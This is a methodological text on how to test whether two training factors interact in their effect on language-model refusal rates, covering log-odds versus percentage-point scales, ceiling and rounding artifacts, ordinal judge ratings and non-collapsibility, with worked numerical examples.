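Suppose four hypothetical models have log-odds of refusal of −4 with neither factor, −1.5 with A only, −1.5 with B only and 1 with both. Each factor adds 2.5 whether or not the other is present, so the factors do not interact on the log-odds scale. The corresponding refusal rates are 1.8%, 18.2%, 18.2% and 73.1%.

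The refusal rates with each factor alone add up to 36.5%, and the rate with both factors is 36.6 points higher than that sum. At least 36.6% of the prompts therefore need both factors. At most 1.8% also get a refusal from the model with neither factor, so joint necessity in the strict sense holds for at least 34.8%. If neither factor ever causes a failure to refuse, the minimum rises to 38.4% and the maximum is 54.9%, the drop in the refusal rate when the fully trained model loses one factor.

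This interaction is removable under the rule for two-by-two tables, and it disappears on the log-odds scale. But more than a third of the prompts would no longer be refused if either factor were missing, so the interaction is not an artifact.

The absence of a log-odds interaction places no restriction on p11, p10 and p01. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, note that for any values of these rates strictly between 0 and 100%, some value of p00 makes the effects add up in log-odds. In percentage points, such a value of p00 exists for only two thirds of the possible combinations. It does not exist when the basic test succeeds, because p00 would have to be negative.

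Real data can show the same contrast. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, analyses a study of 4,897 people in which 4.37% of those who were under 40 and not overweight developed high blood pressure. The rate was 14.68% among those who were only older, 11.05% among those who were only overweight and 27.23% among those who were both. The rate with both factors is 1.5 points higher than the sum of the rates with one factor, although the interaction in log-odds is slightly negative (−0.22). If nothing else distinguished the groups, at least 1.5% of people would develop high blood pressure if they were both older and heavier, but not if they were only one of these. The excess is small enough to be due to chance.

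Lee also explains that researchers can only calculate bounds because two factors allow nine classes of sufficient cause, and four rates are too few to estimate the size of each class. He raises the lower bound from 1.5% to 4.1% by assuming that two sufficient causes never complete at the same instant, which is what "no redundancy" means in his title. The assumption makes sense for diseases that develop over years but has no obvious equivalent for a single answer to a prompt.

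### Redundancy

The basic test also works for redundancy if we count failures instead of refusals. If no prompt is redundant, then whenever the model with neither factor fails, at least one of the single-factor models fails too, so f00 cannot exceed f10 + f01.

The opening example had failure rates of 50%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 1.8%. Since f00 exceeds f10 + f01 by 26.2 points, at least 26.2% of the prompts fail with neither factor but get a refusal with each factor alone. Strict redundancy also requires the model with both factors to refuse, so subtracting its failure rate lowers the minimum to 24.4%. If neither factor ever causes a failure, the minimum is 28.0%, the size of the negative interaction in percentage points.

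So this example contains demonstrable redundancy and the previous one demonstrable joint necessity, though the log-odds interaction is zero in both.

### Why a high baseline defeats the test

No model can refuse more than 100% of the prompts, so if p10 and p01 add up to 100% or more, p11 cannot exceed their sum and the test for joint necessity cannot succeed. In the opening example, they add up to 176%.

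The table below uses the two factors from the joint-necessity example and varies only the prompts. The log-odds for all four models increase by 1.5 with each column to the right.

| | Hard prompts | Medium prompts | Easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1.8% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| A only | 18.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| B only | 18.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Both | 73.1% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Log-odds interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
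| Prompts shown to need both | at least 36.6% | none | none |
| Prompts shown to need only one of the two | none | none | at least 36.6% |

A researcher can prove joint necessity on the hard prompts and redundancy on the easy ones, but neither on the medium prompts. If neither factor ever causes a failure, the share of medium prompts that need both could be anywhere from zero to 42.4%, and the share of redundant prompts would equal it. Failing to prove either is therefore not evidence that the factors work independently.

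The same four rates can never pass both basic tests. They can pass the test for joint necessity only if the single-factor refusal rates add up to less than 100%, and the test for redundancy only if those rates add up to more. High scores therefore bias what researchers can find. When two measures each produce refusals on more than half of a benchmark, researchers can use the rates to prove that the measures are redundant for some prompts, but not that any prompt needs both.

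The test is harder to pass with three factors. Showing that some prompts need all three requires the fully trained model's refusal rate to exceed the sum of the rates of the three models that each lack one factor. If each of those models refuses a third of the prompts, the sum is already 100% and the test cannot succeed. VanderWeele and Richardson applied the test to bladder cancer, using data on smoking and two gene variants from 406 people. The estimates suggested a three-way interaction only under the assumption that none of the three factors ever protects anyone, and the sample was too small for a confident conclusion with or without that assumption.

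### Response patterns prompt by prompt

Epidemiologists rely on rates because they see each person in only one condition. If someone smoked for 30 years, epidemiologists cannot observe what would have happened to that person without smoking. VanderWeele and Richardson say that it is typically impossible to know one individual's full response pattern, even from a randomised experiment.

A language model researcher can give the same prompt to all four models. If each model always gives the same answer to a prompt, she can count the prompts that need both factors. In the opening example, if neither factor ever causes a failure, the rates show only that between 0 and 101 of 1,000 prompts need both factors and between 280 and 381 are redundant. Counting would give the exact numbers. She can also check the assumption that neither factor causes failures by looking for prompts that a model refuses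 without A and answers harmfully with it.

The rates alone show how many refusals the fully trained model would lose without A, but we need the patterns to tell whether it would lose refusals on the same prompts without B.

Counting also avoids the limit on p10 + p01, but it doesn't completely avoid the ceiling effect. A prompt that all four models refuse provides no information about either factor, and an easy benchmark consists mostly of such prompts.

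### Sampled answers and repeated training runs

A language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* points out that if an event is not determined to occur, nothing can be a sufficient condition for it. Strictly speaking, then, no combination of training factors would be a sufficient cause of refusal.

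VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, deal with this problem by giving each individual a probability of the outcome under each combination of exposures. A prompt would then have four refusal probabilities, one for each model.

The basic test still works in a modified form. If p11 exceeds p10 + p01, then for at least one prompt, the refusal probability with both factors must exceed the sum of the two single-factor probabilities. If this were true of no prompt, it could not be true of the averages over all prompts.

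Counting patterns from one answer per model is less reliable. Suppose neither factor has any effect and all four models refuse every prompt half the time. The chance that only the model with both factors refuses is one in 16, so about 62 prompts in 1,000 would appear to need both factors for a refusal. The basic test avoids this error because 50% does not exceed 50% + 50%.

A researcher can avoid this mistake by sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing refusal probabilities one prompt at a time. This can also reveal joint necessity that averaging across prompts would miss. For example, the models might refuse the harder of two prompts 0%, 10%, 10% and 90% of the time and the easier one 60%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the time. The averages of 30%, 50%, 50% and 95% fail the test, but the harder prompt alone passes it by 70 points. With thousands of prompts, some will pass by chance, and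 the analysis has to allow for that.

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether it makes sense to ask what a differently trained model would have answered on the same occasion. The computer scientist Judea Pearl assumes that unobserved variables settle every outcome, so the question has a definite answer. The statistician Philip Dawid denies that such variables always exist and considers the question meaningless when they do not. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) rejects universal determinism but still considers the question meaningful. He argues that if a causal model includes every relevant cause, the outcomes under different conditions must be statistically independent. He thinks such complete models are achievable for systems that people have built, including AI systems.

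On that view, the probability that only the model with both factors refuses the harder prompt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or about 73%. Developers can mostly ignore the dispute, because they care about how often a model will refuse in future and can estimate that directly.

Training also introduces chance variation. Two runs of the same recipe can start from different random weights or see the data in a different order, and the resulting models may refuse different prompts. With one run per recipe, a researcher learns which of these four models refuse a prompt, but not whether the recipe needs both factors. Testing more prompts does not remove this variation. If refusal rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of p11 − p10 − p01 would be at least 5.2 points even on a benchmark of unlimited size. Variation between runs would be very unlikely to produce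 an excess of 36.6 points, but it could easily produce an excess of 5.

### Do additive pushes past a threshold count?

Suppose that a model refuses once its tendency to refuse passes a threshold, and that A and B each raise this tendency by 2.5 on every prompt. A prompt that needs an increase of 2 is then refused with either factor, while one that needs an increase of 4 is refused only with both. If the distances to the threshold follow a logistic distribution, these assumptions reproduce the refusal rates for the hard prompts in the table above. In that case, 54.9% of the hard prompts need both factors, even though A raises the tendency by the same amount with or without B.

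One can argue that this is genuine dependence, because removing either factor removes the refusal. VanderWeele and Richardson describe a "descriptive interpretation" of sufficient causes that supports this view. Under it, sufficient causes only summarise response patterns and imply nothing about the mechanism.

The opposing argument is that the factors did not act on each other. Almost any two helpful measures will jointly push some prompts past a threshold, so finding such prompts may reflect the difficulty of the benchmark more than the training. The closest published support comes from Berrington de González and Cox, who wrote about scales, not thresholds. They discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Since 43.1 exceeds 21.7 + 10.2, these estimates pass the basic test. But they were also statistically compatible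 with purely additive risks, which would give 30.9, and far below the 221.3 that multiplication would give. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that the data cannot be used to distinguish independent action on one scale from negative interaction on another, and that the biological knowledge needed to do so is rarely available.

An example from VanderWeele and Richardson gives another reason for caution about inferring a shared mechanism when an outcome requires both factors. Either of two proteins is enough to block a trait, and each of two gene variants removes a different one. The trait therefore appears only in people with both variants, even though the variants act on separate proteins and do not jointly activate any mechanism. Similarly, A might close one route to a harmful answer and B another, so both would be needed to prevent a harmful answer to a prompt that can work through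 either route.

A developer who may lose one of the factors should count threshold cases in full, because the model gives the harmful answer whatever the mechanism. But these cases should not be taken as evidence that data filtering changes what a model learns from preference training.

Prompt-by-prompt results can at least test the simplest threshold model, in which each factor's push toward refusal is the same on every prompt. Under that model, the factor with the larger push must by itself produce a refusal on every prompt where the other factor alone does. If some prompts are refused under A alone but not B alone, and others under B alone but not A alone, more often than sampling noise can explain, then the pushes vary across prompts. They might still add together on each prompt, so this result would not prove that one factor changes the effect of the other.

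## Simulations: how bounded and graded scores create false interactions

A researcher often cannot tell from four refusal rates whether an apparent interaction comes from the factors or from the scale. A simulation lets her check, because she writes the rule that generates the data. If the rule contains no interaction, any interaction her analysis reports is a false positive. A test at the usual 5% level should produce false positives in about 5% of these datasets.

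### Four kinds of outcome

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, ran such simulations for psychology. They gave each simulated person two independent, normally distributed traits, x and z, and an underlying score

C = b0 + b1x + b2z + b3xz.

Here b1 and b2 are the effects of the two traits, and b3 is the interaction, which they always set to zero. They turned C into one of four kinds of outcome, fitted an ordinary linear regression that included the product xz, and tested whether its coefficient differed from zero. For every combination of settings, they simulated 10,000 datasets, each with between 250 and 1,000 people.

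| Outcome | How C determines it | False interaction if both effects are positive | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Logistic curve | Negative when "yes" is the more common answer | Logistic regression |
| Count | Poisson distribution with mean e^C | Positive | Poisson regression |
| Score with a floor | Any value below the floor becomes the floor | Positive | Tobit regression |
| Score with unequal units | An exponential curve stretches the upper end | Positive | None |

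The yes/no outcome is the one most like a refusal. With b1 and b2 both equal to 1, the linear model worked properly when b0 was 0 (a 50% rate of "yes") but produced too many false positives at every sample size when b0 was 2 (88%). Larger samples made the problem worse because they reduced the uncertainty around a biased estimate without reducing the bias. False positives were too common at all the sample sizes tested when more than 75% of answers were "yes", and in larger samples they were too common even at rates just above 50%. Weaker effects (0.25 and 0.75) produced fewer false positives in small samples.

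This pattern follows from Domingue and colleagues' approximation of the logistic curve, 1/2 + C/4 − C³/48. Expanding C³ produces the term −b0b1b2xz/8, which contains a product of x and z that was not in the rule. Under this approximation, the false interaction grows with the product of the two effects and disappears if either effect or b0 is zero. For four models trained with and without each of two factors, b0 corresponds to the average of their log-odds. That average was zero for the medium prompts in the previous section (7.6%, 50%, 50% and 92.4%), and so was their interaction in percentage points.

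False positives can accumulate quickly. Suppose that, of four models, the one with neither factor refuses 73.1% of prompts, and the factors add exactly in log-odds. The table gives the approximate chance that a test in percentage points finds a significant interaction, assuming independent errors.

| Prompts per model | Each factor adds 0.5 to the log-odds | Each factor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 21% |
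| 500 | 10% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 96% |

Logistic regression kept false positives at 5% in the simulations, as expected when a logistic rule generates the data. A later section covers data generated by other rules.

The results for counts are relevant to studies that count harmful answers per conversation. The linear model's false interaction was roughly b1 × b2, so it grew with both effects. Even when b2 was zero, the false positive rate exceeded 5%, because counts vary more when their mean is higher and the linear model underestimated the uncertainty in its estimates. That excess did not grow with sample size. Poisson regression solved both problems, though Domingue and colleagues note that real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

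When the score had a floor, the false-positive rate was high even in modest samples where the floor affected few people. In their simulations, a floor at −1 changes about 28% of the scores, and they call the resulting error rate catastrophic. Tobit regression, which treats a score at the floor as "this value or lower", brought the rate back to normal. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling, except that the false interaction is negative when both factors help.

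They tested no remedy for unequal units, because an analyst rarely knows how a scale is stretched. A benchmark could have this problem without anyone noticing. If a test has too many easy or too many hard items for the people taking it, the total score can become a curved function of ability.

Robust standard errors, which some researchers use as a safeguard, do not help here. They stay valid when the amount of noise varies across the data, but the estimate itself is wrong. Domingue and colleagues also give a real example, a study by Coleman and co-workers of genetic risk, trauma and depression. The linear analysis found a significant interaction and the logistic analysis did not.

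### False on which scale?

These results are false only if the underlying score C is what matters. If a researcher only wants to know how many percentage points a factor adds, an interaction in the linear model can be real.

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show that the choice of scale can reverse which group appears to benefit more. In their simulated example, a company offers mentoring to a random tenth of its 10,000 employees and randomly assigns half its workforce to work on site during a pandemic. Mentoring lowers resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% on site. The reduction in percentage points is about four times as large on site (13.9 against 3.4). But mentoring prevents 76% of resignations among remote workers and only 30% on site, and its effect in log-odds is also larger for remote workers.

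Academic fields differ in how they assess interactions. Psychologists tend to interpret the coefficient from a logistic regression. The methodologist Uri Simonsohn distinguishes "conceptual" interactions, in which variables influence each other, from "mechanical" ones produced by a nonlinear model. An editorial in the *American Sociological Review* told authors not to draw conclusions about interaction from the logistic coefficient. Rohrer and Arslan reject both habits and want researchers to justify the scale for each question.

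Rohrer and Arslan are firmer about ceilings caused by poor measurement. They simulated two groups in which a predictor had the same effect, then capped the outcome. The slope became flatter in the group nearer the cap, so an ordinary regression would show a false interaction. The interaction disappeared when they used a regression that treated capped values as "this much or more". A larger difference between the groups makes the distortion worse because it pushes one group closer to the cap. They concede that estimates of a single factor's effect are often still sound despite such measurement problems, but warn that estimates of interactions are not.

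This argument applies only if the quantity of interest continues past the limit. Nobody can have fewer than zero children, and no model can refuse more than 100% of a fixed set of prompts. But one answer rated 5 out of 5 for harmlessness may be much safer than another with the same rating.

A ceiling can also hide an order reversal. Suppose the latent scores are 60 with neither factor, 90 with A, 130 with B and 110 with both. A raises the score by 30 without B but lowers it by 20 with B. Capping the scores at 100 gives 60, 90, 100 and 100, the same scores as in the earlier example with additive effects.

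### How rounding bends an additive effect

A judge model is a language model that rates another model's responses, here for harmlessness. Suppose each response has an underlying degree of harmlessness that can take any value, and the judge gives a 5 if this value is above 4.5, a 4 if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down to 1.

Suppose also that the underlying values of each model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each training factor raises their mean by 1.

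| Model | Mean of underlying values | Share rated 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 3 | 7% | 3.00 |
| A only | 4 | 31% | 3.93 |
| B only | 4 | 31% | 3.93 |
| Both | 5 | 69% | 4.62 |

A raises the average rating by 0.93 on its own but by only 0.69 when B is present, so the interaction is −0.24. The only difference between the two comparisons is that more responses already earn a 5 with B, and A cannot raise those ratings further.

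Rounding can also create an interaction in the middle of the scale, as *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Suppose the underlying value is 2.2 and each of two factors adds 0.2. With one factor the value is 2.4 and the rating stays at 2. With both factors the value reaches 2.6, so the rating goes up to 3.

Enough variation between responses largely removes this second effect. If underlying values vary around those means with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interaction in the average rating is still 0.53. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls to about 0.005. The ceiling in the table remains a problem even with that much variation.

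### A test on answers from language models

Rahul and colleagues measured how often rounding produces false interactions. They study bias, so their factors are identity labels in a prompt, not parts of training. Language models read descriptions of 10,000 invented people with attributes such as age, religion and gender identity, and rated each person on 82 questionnaire items with four or five answer options. The team tested whether 738 pairs of attributes changed the answers by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

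To check their method, they also built 150 datasets in which the effects were known to be purely additive before rounding. They made 50 from the real answers of each of three open models. For each model, they estimated the effect of each attribute and added these effects together for every person. They then added noise by shuffling the unexplained part of the answers among people, and rounded the results to the answer options.

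The researchers' test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets, but it did so in 20.0%. That figure excludes alarms for pairs where they calculated that rounding alone would create a detectable interaction, about 3 of the 738 pairs in an average dataset. Counting every alarm raises the rate to 40.0%, which the researchers acknowledge is the official figure under a literal reading of their preregistered plan.

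Other methods did worse. Regressions that tested each questionnaire item separately produced false positives in at least 99% of the rounded datasets, even with a correction for the number of tests. The team ran two further methods on only 30 datasets, and these produced false positives in 97% and 73% of them.

Rahul and colleagues argue that rounding creates real interactions on the answer scale and that their test correctly detects them. In a separate check, they kept the rounded noise but adjusted the expected answers so that the effects added up exactly on the answer scale. The test then detected an interaction in 122 of 2,600 datasets, or 4.7%.

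The control supports that conclusion. It also means that a better significance test would not help someone interested in the underlying scale, because the factors' effects on the average ratings are actually not additive.

The study also shows that a weaker standard of evidence produces false positives. Many audits report an interaction when a combination of attributes has a larger effect than either attribute alone, but two additive effects in the same direction easily meet that criterion. In synthetic data without rounding or interactions, an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs met it and passed the significance test that audits commonly use. A claim that two alignment measures "work better together than either does alone" has the same weakness.

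### When the spread of ratings differs

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at how psychologists analyse rating scales. Ratings are ordinal, meaning their order is known but the distances between them may not be equal. In three leading journals, every article that mentioned Likert scales (scales of agreement or similar ratings) and analysed ordinal data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. There were 68 such articles, according to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides.

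Their simulations showed that treating ratings as numbers can produce an effect where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. All three errors also occur for interactions in factorial designs, where researchers train models with and without each factor. Averaging several ratings does not solve the problem, so asking the judge model more questions does not either.

An average rating depends on both the mean and the spread of the underlying values. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* includes a graph showing groups with identical underlying means but very different average ratings, and cases where the group with the higher underlying mean gets the lower average rating.

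The five-point scale above can reproduce such a reversal. Responses with an underlying mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 get an average rating of 4.23, while responses with a lower mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 get 4.48. The more variable responses average lower because they get more poor ratings, and the maximum rating of 5 prevents their best responses from fully offsetting those.

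Unequal variability qualifies the rule that no change of scale can remove an order reversal. Suppose the underlying means are 3.5 with neither factor, 4 with A, 4.5 with B and 5 with both, so that A always adds 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first three models and 2 for the last, the average ratings are about 3.50, 4.00, 4.48 and 4.23. A raises the average rating without B and lowers it with B, although the underlying means are additive. The rule requires a single increasing curve that connects the means to the ratings, and no such curve exists here. The factors do interact in their effect on variability, since only their combination raises the standard deviation.

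### Ordered-probit models

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the underlying distribution instead of averaging the category numbers. For a model whose responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rating of k or lower is

Φ((t_k − μ)/σ).

Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution below v, and t_k is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1. The researcher estimates the thresholds together with μ and σ for each model, then tests the interaction in the four values of μ.

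A scale with five categories provides enough information to separate a change in the mean from a change in the spread. Each of the four models contributes four independent proportions, or 16 in total. The analysis has to estimate four means, four standard deviations and four thresholds, but the researcher can fix two thresholds to set the units, which leaves ten unknowns. Refusal rates provide only one proportion per model, which is not enough to separate the two changes.

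The approach assumes that the underlying values are normally distributed and that the thresholds are the same for all four models. The second assumption fails if, for example, preference training makes answers more polite and the judge grades polite answers more leniently. The assumed shape of the distribution can also change the conclusion. Rohrer and Arslan cite work by Bond and Lang, who could make the apparent decline in American women's happiness relative to men's since the 1970s disappear by assuming that happiness is skewed to the left.

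Ordered-probit analysis also cannot distinguish two models if all their responses get a 5, because any sufficiently high mean fits both sets of ratings. Only a harder test or a finer scale can separate them.

Models can also use distributions other than the normal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, describe three families of models for ordered categories and provide software for fitting them. The ordered-probit model belongs to the cumulative family, in which each category covers a range of one underlying scale. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulation, a cumulative model with equally spaced thresholds removed the interaction that rounding had created.

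Converting ratings to ranks may not avoid these assumptions. *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* reports that a popular rank-based test for interactions fails on yes/no counts and on rating scales with 5, 7 or 11 levels.

Ordinal models can also support an interaction. In real answers, Rahul and colleagues found that 10 of 13 language models attributed less anxiety to people described as both transgender and queer than the two labels separately predicted. Ordinal models gave an interaction in the same direction, so neither a ceiling nor treating ratings as numbers explains it. But rewording the prompts weakened or removed the effect in most of the language models, and changing the outcome scale cannot fix that sensitivity to wording.

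### All-or-nothing scores

Language model researchers had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be missing from smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. An exact-match score gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model independently gets each token right with probability p, it gets a five-token answer right with probability p⁵. As p grows steadily, the exact-match score stays near zero at first and then rises quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement looked smoother.

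The same curve can create an interaction between two training factors. Suppose that a model passes a five-turn safety test only if it behaves safely in every turn, and that the turns are independent. If the chance of a safe turn is 60% with neither factor, 75% with either one and 90% with both, the factors' effects on that chance add up exactly. But the pass rates are 7.8% with neither factor, 23.7% with either one and 59.0% with both, an interaction of +19.4 points.

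Later work has supported the point about metrics, but not the claim that metrics explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, even with continuous metrics.

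## Calculations: where the log-odds scale fails as a remedy

Logistic regression may not prevent false interactions near 100%, even though log-odds have no upper limit. It kept false positives at 5% in simulations by Domingue and colleagues, but those simulations used a logistic rule to generate the yes/no outcomes, and the regression included every variable in that rule. A researcher who studies refusals can't count on either condition. Statisticians also disagree about whether log-odds are the right scale for a yes/no outcome.

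### What the product term measures

A researcher who fits a logistic regression to four models estimates

log-odds of refusal = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB,

where A and B equal 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient on the product term, b3, is the interaction in log-odds. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that it is not the interaction in probabilities, and that the two can have opposite signs. Take the four models that refuse 50%, 88.1%, 88.1% and 98.2% of prompts, and suppose the last one did slightly better, with log-odds of 4.5 instead of 4 (98.9%). Then b3 would be +0.5, while the interaction in percentage points would be −27.3.

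Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, show where the discrepancy comes from. For two continuous variables x1 and x2, the interaction in probabilities is

b3·p(1 − p) + (b1 + b3x2)(b2 + b3x1)·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If b3 is zero, the first term vanishes and the second becomes b1b2·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is negative at refusal rates above 50% when both effects are positive. For factors that are either present or absent, the formula reduces to p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, the interaction in percentage points.

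Ai and Norton found 72 articles, published in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000, that used product terms in nonlinear models. By their standard, none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Norton and colleagues also object to calling exp(b3) an odds ratio, because it is A's odds ratio with B divided by A's odds ratio without B. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents exp(b3) as the epidemiologists' measure of interaction on the odds-ratio scale and gives Ai and Norton's definition as an alternative. The textbook's treatment seems better, since b3 correctly measures interaction in terms of odds.

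Interactions in probabilities have a drawback too, because they vary with the difficulty of the prompts. In the earlier example, the interaction was +38.4 points on the hard prompts and −38.4 on the easy ones, although b3 was zero on both. Ai and Norton recommend computing the interaction for every observation and reporting the average, which here would be zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, agrees with the econometrician William Greene, who considers such averages close to meaningless and would plot the whole range.

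### Does compression count as an interaction?

Political scientists call the flattening of the logistic curve near 0 and 1 "compression." In *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010) consider hypotheses about the probability of an event. They dispute the usual test, which reports an interaction only if the coefficient on the product term is statistically significant. If a hypothesis concerns probabilities, compression produces the interaction it predicts. On this view, a researcher who expects an interaction from compression alone can leave the product term out.

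Rainey (2016), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, accepts that compression can matter but rejects testing for it with a logistic regression that omits the product term. Such a regression has to fit a logistic curve to any pair of effects, and the curve itself produces an interaction in percentage points. Suppose four models refuse 50%, 70%, 70% and 90% of prompts, so the effects add up exactly in percentage points. A logistic regression without a product term fits rates of about 47.9%, 72.1%, 72.1% and 87.9%. The fitted interaction is −8.4 points instead of zero, and testing more prompts would only make the researcher more certain of it. Rainey's simulations confirm that omitting the term biases researchers towards finding interactions, sometimes heavily.

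When compression alone produces a true interaction in probabilities, including the product term makes that interaction harder to detect, as Rainey concedes in the *Online Appendix for “Compression and Conditional Effects”*. He replies that researchers must first hold a test's false positives to a fixed rate, usually 5%, and only then maximise its power. This argument is decisive for four trained models. With the product term, the regression has four coefficients for four rates and reproduces them exactly, so the researcher can compute the interaction on any scale without assuming a curve.

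She loses that freedom once she adds other variables, such as prompt category. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, simulated cases where theory is too weak to determine the form of the model. Many of the models they tried, including logit and probit, gave 95% confidence intervals that were too narrow. Alignment researchers also lack a strong enough theory, since none implies that the effects of data filtering and preference training add up in log-odds.

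### Counting harmful answers

Simonsohn proposes settling the dispute by asking what the researcher wants to know. His example is a school that texts parents when a student misses a homework assignment. If the question is whether the student will get an A, the text doesn't help a student who would have gotten one anyway, and the analysis should include the ceiling's effect. If grades are only a proxy for involvement in the class, a student with an A can still become more involved, so the ceiling is a nuisance and b3 is the better measure.

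A developer who counts harmful answers is asking the first kind of question. In the 50/88/88/98 example, A prevents 381 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts without B and only 101 with it. A adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but the harm to people depends on the number of harmful answers. Epidemiologists prefer differences in rates for the same reason when deciding where a treatment would spare the most people.

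But benchmark requests are rarely the ones that arrive in deployment. If real users' requests are more persuasive than the benchmark's, the differences in percentage points will not carry over, and the interaction may even change sign. To predict the number of harmful answers on new prompts, the developer needs a model of how rates change with difficulty. Log-odds are a reasonable first guess, and she can convert the predictions back into numbers of harmful answers. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, recommend much the same procedure for models of social networks. In their data on friendships at a school, two tendencies reinforced each other when friendships formed but partly substituted for each other when friendships continued, and the coefficients did not show this difference.

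Log-odds are useful if the factors' effects are additive on that scale. But effects that are additive on every prompt can still appear to interact in the results for the whole benchmark.

### Mixed prompt sets

Suppose half of the prompts in a benchmark name a crime outright, so every model refuses them. On the other half, the log-odds of refusal are −2 with neither factor, 0 with either one alone and 2 with both.

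| Model | Blatant half | Other half | Log-odds, other half | Whole benchmark | Log-odds, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 100% | 11.9% | −2 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| A only | 100% | 50.0% | 0 | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| B only | 100% | 50.0% | 0 | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| Both | 100% | 88.1% | 2 | 94.0% | 2.76 |
| Interaction | 0 points | 0 points | 0 | 0 points | +0.80 |

No prompt where log-odds are defined has a log-odds interaction, yet pooling the rates produces one of +0.80. With 500 prompts per model, a standard test would find it statistically significant about 88% of the time. If the models complied with every prompt in the first half instead of refusing, the pooled interaction would reverse sign, to −0.80.

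The cause is non-collapsibility, meaning that the odds ratio for a whole group need not be an average of the odds ratios within its subgroups. This can happen even when no prompt has a rate of exactly 100%. Suppose there are two equally common types of prompt, on which the model with neither factor has log-odds of −2 and 2, and each factor adds 2 on every prompt. The pooled rates are then 50.0% with neither factor, 74.1% with either one alone and 93.9% with both. On the log-odds scale, these pooled rates give A an effect of 1.05 without B, instead of 2, and produce a false interaction of +0.63. This is not confounding, since all four models answered the same prompts.

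Percentage points do not have this fault, because the pooled interaction in points is always the plain average of the interactions on the individual prompts. Ratios of failure rates can have it, depending on which prompts are pooled. Adding prompts that every model refuses does not change the ratios, because it multiplies all four failure rates by the same number.

Gotthardt and Steglich describe the same problem in network research. They report work by Duxbury showing that unexplained variation affects a model's coefficients, including those for interactions, even when the omitted variables are unrelated to the included ones. Duxbury and Wertsching found that coefficients pooled across networks with different amounts of unexplained variation can have the wrong sign. Pooling several safety benchmarks carries a similar risk.

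Real prompt sets can be about as mixed as the one in the table. *RAW* (2026), which estimates how a refusal affects whether users come back, reports that Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its pool. Nearly half of the pool had an estimated refusal probability above 90%, so the rest must have averaged roughly 40%. The predictable refusals added so little to the estimate that this model failed the study's precision criterion.

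Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of the effect on odds in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Their factors are features of the prompts, not of training. They asked language models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and varied the country, whether the request was about organising other people, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Four models developed in China refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of otherwise identical requests about foreign countries, which gives an odds ratio of about 20. Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 311 from a logistic regression that also includes the model, the topic and the other features of the request, although the coefficient in their table, 5.20, corresponds to 181. The design is balanced, so confounding can't explain why the regression's odds ratio is so much larger. Most of the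 increase probably comes from non-collapsibility, though extreme rates in some cells can also inflate such estimates.

The interaction also changes. Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 30.1 percentage points for requests that supported the government and by 24.0 for requests that opposed it. The interaction is −0.34 when calculated from pooled log-odds and −0.86 in the regression.

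### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The remedy is to compare the four models on each prompt before combining results across prompts. A mixed-effects logistic regression gives every prompt its own starting log-odds and usually assumes that these follow a normal distribution. A benchmark with a large block of prompts that every model refuses violates that assumption. Conditional logistic regression avoids the assumption by using only the prompts on which the models gave different answers. In the example, the blatant half of the prompts drops out and the estimated interaction is zero, apart from sampling error. Both methods still assume that a factor adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prompt.

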